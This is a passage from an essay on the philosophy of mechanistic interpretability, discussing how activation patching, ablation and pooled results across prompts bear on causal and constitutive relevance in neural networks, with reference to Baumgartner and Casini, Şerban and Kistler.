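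| Context | Change in $p$ between runs | Slope of $y$ with respect to $p$ | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(The slope in context 1 equals $q$, here taken halfway between the two runs.) Patching in the opposite direction also has no effect, but patching $q$ changes the output in contexts 1 and 3.

Separate experiments, such as recording from a part on one occasion and silencing it on another, can measure the change in $p$ in one context and the slope in another. Patching between two runs in the same context avoids this problem because it tests how the value that the input produced affects the output.

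Whether a null result for $p$ is correct in context 1 depends on what counts as a component. In that context, the system could not copy a 1 if $p$ were 0, so anyone who counts the bicycle's bracket as a component should count $p$ too. Patching does not detect standing conditions because it implements the process reading.

According to Baumgartner and Casini, the test for contributing causes is both sufficient and necessary on the process reading, at least under ideal conditions, which require the experimenter to know the existing paths, intervene surgically and keep the background stable. Biologists can rarely do all of this, but researchers routinely can with a neural network. Patching might therefore seem to provide the rule for irrelevance that the 2021 criterion lacks.

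Redundancy limits what patching one component at a time can show. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' majority-vote example, patching one of the three voters changes nothing in either direction, so an experimenter would have to patch combinations of voters to discover that each one contributes.

### How pooled results bring the error back

In Baumgartner and Casini's example, the context is a separate variable. A language model has the same weights for every prompt, so differences in context have to come from the text, such as its language, format or subject. Experimenters often average over prompts that differ in all these ways.

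The error returns if a researcher averages the change in $p$ and the slope separately. Across the three contexts, $p$ changes by 1/3 on average and the average slope is 1/2, so their product suggests an effect of 1/6, even though the patch has zero effect in every context. Averaging the patch effects directly does not create the error, since the average of three zeros is zero. Xu's two-stage search for circuits leaves room for the error, since a group of heads could pass both the recording and the ablation stage if its heads varied on some of the prompts and mattered on others.

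Patching between prompts from different contexts can also produce a false positive. If the base run has $x = 0$ in context 2 and the source run has $x = 1$ in context 3, the patch sets $p$ to 1 and raises the output from 0 to 1. Because the runs differ in both context and $x$, the result does not show which one changed the output.

Mean ablation has the same weakness. If all contexts and inputs are equally common, the overall average of $p$ is 0.5. Setting $p$ to this value in context 1 at $x = 1$ lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. The averages within the three contexts are 1, 0 and 0.5, and setting $p$ to the average for its own context has no effect. Wang and colleagues took a similar precaution in their study of indirect objects when they averaged separately within each sentence template.

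Pooling results across different kinds of text can produce a misleading circuit even when every edge in it is genuine. Suppose that information passes from head $A$ through head $B$ to head $D$ on questions, and from head $C$ through $B$ to head $E$ on stories. A search over both kinds of text can correctly find all four edges, but the resulting diagram also contains a path from $A$ through $B$ to $E$, which the network may never use. Checking the path on individual prompts, or at least on each kind of text separately, would expose the mistake.

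Sometimes a researcher wants to explain the influence of context itself. With $x$ fixed at 1, moving from context 2 to context 1 changes both $p$ and $y$ from 0 to 1, and patching $p$ alone from context 1 into context 2 changes $y$ in the same way. So $p$ lies on an active route from the context to the output. This makes $p$ relevant to how the system responds to the context, though it is irrelevant to how the system responds to $x$. A claim that a head is part of a mechanism is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which differences between inputs the mechanism responds to.

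### Whether the loss of a separate relation matters

Şerban agrees with Baumgartner and Casini that the revision reduces constitution to causal mediation. She cites classic experiments on the action potential, a neuron's electrical pulse, which meet the criterion's formal requirements without needing a constitutive interpretation. She argues that several defences of a separate relation, including appeals to mechanistic levels, all fail once constitution is identified with causal betweenness. But she denies that this undermines mechanistic explanation, whose power she attributes to sophisticated methods for studying complex causal structures at several scales.

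This departs from her earlier work. In *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, Şerban and Holm defended a non-causal theory of constitution as a better description of how neuroscientists study memory.

Her later position suits philosophers who regard interpretability as a search for mechanisms. Kästner and Crook's biological approach to trained networks requires finding working parts, but not showing that they stand in a special relation to the whole. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza (2026) proposes explaining deep networks in three steps, which are roughly decomposition (dividing the network into parts), localization (working out what each part does) and recomposition (showing how the parts together produce the behaviour). Rabiza argues that this strategy can reveal elements that traditional methods of explaining AI overlook. Causal evidence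 is enough for all three steps. Ablation and patching contribute mainly to localization, while running a circuit with everything else ablated is a form of recomposition.

Researchers may still need the distinctions philosophers draw, even if constitution turns out to be a kind of causation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams et al., 2025) argues that the field needs philosophers as ongoing partners to help clarify its concepts and refine its methods. One useful distinction is between a standing condition and a part on an active route, since ablating either can break a behaviour.

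### What remains of constitution in a network

Baumgartner and Casini want to keep constitution separate from causation and defend a theory called No De-Coupling. Its central idea is that nobody can change a phenomenon without changing at least one of its components. More exactly, a component belongs to a minimal set of the phenomenon's parts such that every cause of the phenomenon also changes some member of the set, however many further causes researchers take into account. On this theory both kidneys are components of the body's regulation of its blood plasma, but the bicycle's bracket is not a component of cycling. Researchers infer such a coupling inductively, from repeated failures to break it.

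*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a post on the blog Brains, raises the old objection to mutual manipulability against this theory too. It argues that a whole and its part are not fully distinct, so no cause could reach them by the separate paths that No De-Coupling requires. Baumgartner and Casini hold that the paths are separate simply because the whole and the part are not identical. The disagreement is about how different two things must be to count as separate effects.

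Something like this coupling exists in every neural network. Once the architecture is fixed, the weights determine which output follows each input, so nobody can change that relation without changing a weight. The dependence is not causal, because a network with the new weights already has the new input-output relation. But this dependence does not show which parts contribute to the output. In the four-unit network, altering one weight so that $d = x$ would change the output from $x$ to $3x$, although $d$ currently contributes nothing. A researcher still needs causal tests to find out how the network now copies its input.

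Causal tests cannot settle how the parts of a network combine into larger ones. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, objects that causal betweenness produces a model with a chain of causes on a single level, whereas real mechanisms have parts that themselves have parts. In the circuit for indirect objects, the four S-inhibition heads as a group lie causally between the sentence and the answer, and so does each head in the group. A model with betweenness as its only relation could not show that a head belongs to the group rather than acting before or after it.

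Kistler agrees that interlevel experiments directly reveal only causal relations, but argues that these relations can involve variables at different levels. He proposes building a separate causal model for each suspected component, then merging the models using information about where and when the activities occur. He also doubts that nature has a fundamental level at which a flat model could describe everything. A network does have a lowest level, its individual activations, that a flat model could describe, but describing billions of activations would not show which ones work together as a unit.

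Merging the models is easy for the built-in parts of a network, because the architecture specifies which neurons belong to which layer. It doesn't specify where learned directions belong. In the dispute over the mixed direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network, both sides agreed on the result of every patch, so their disagreement was about parthood, not causation.
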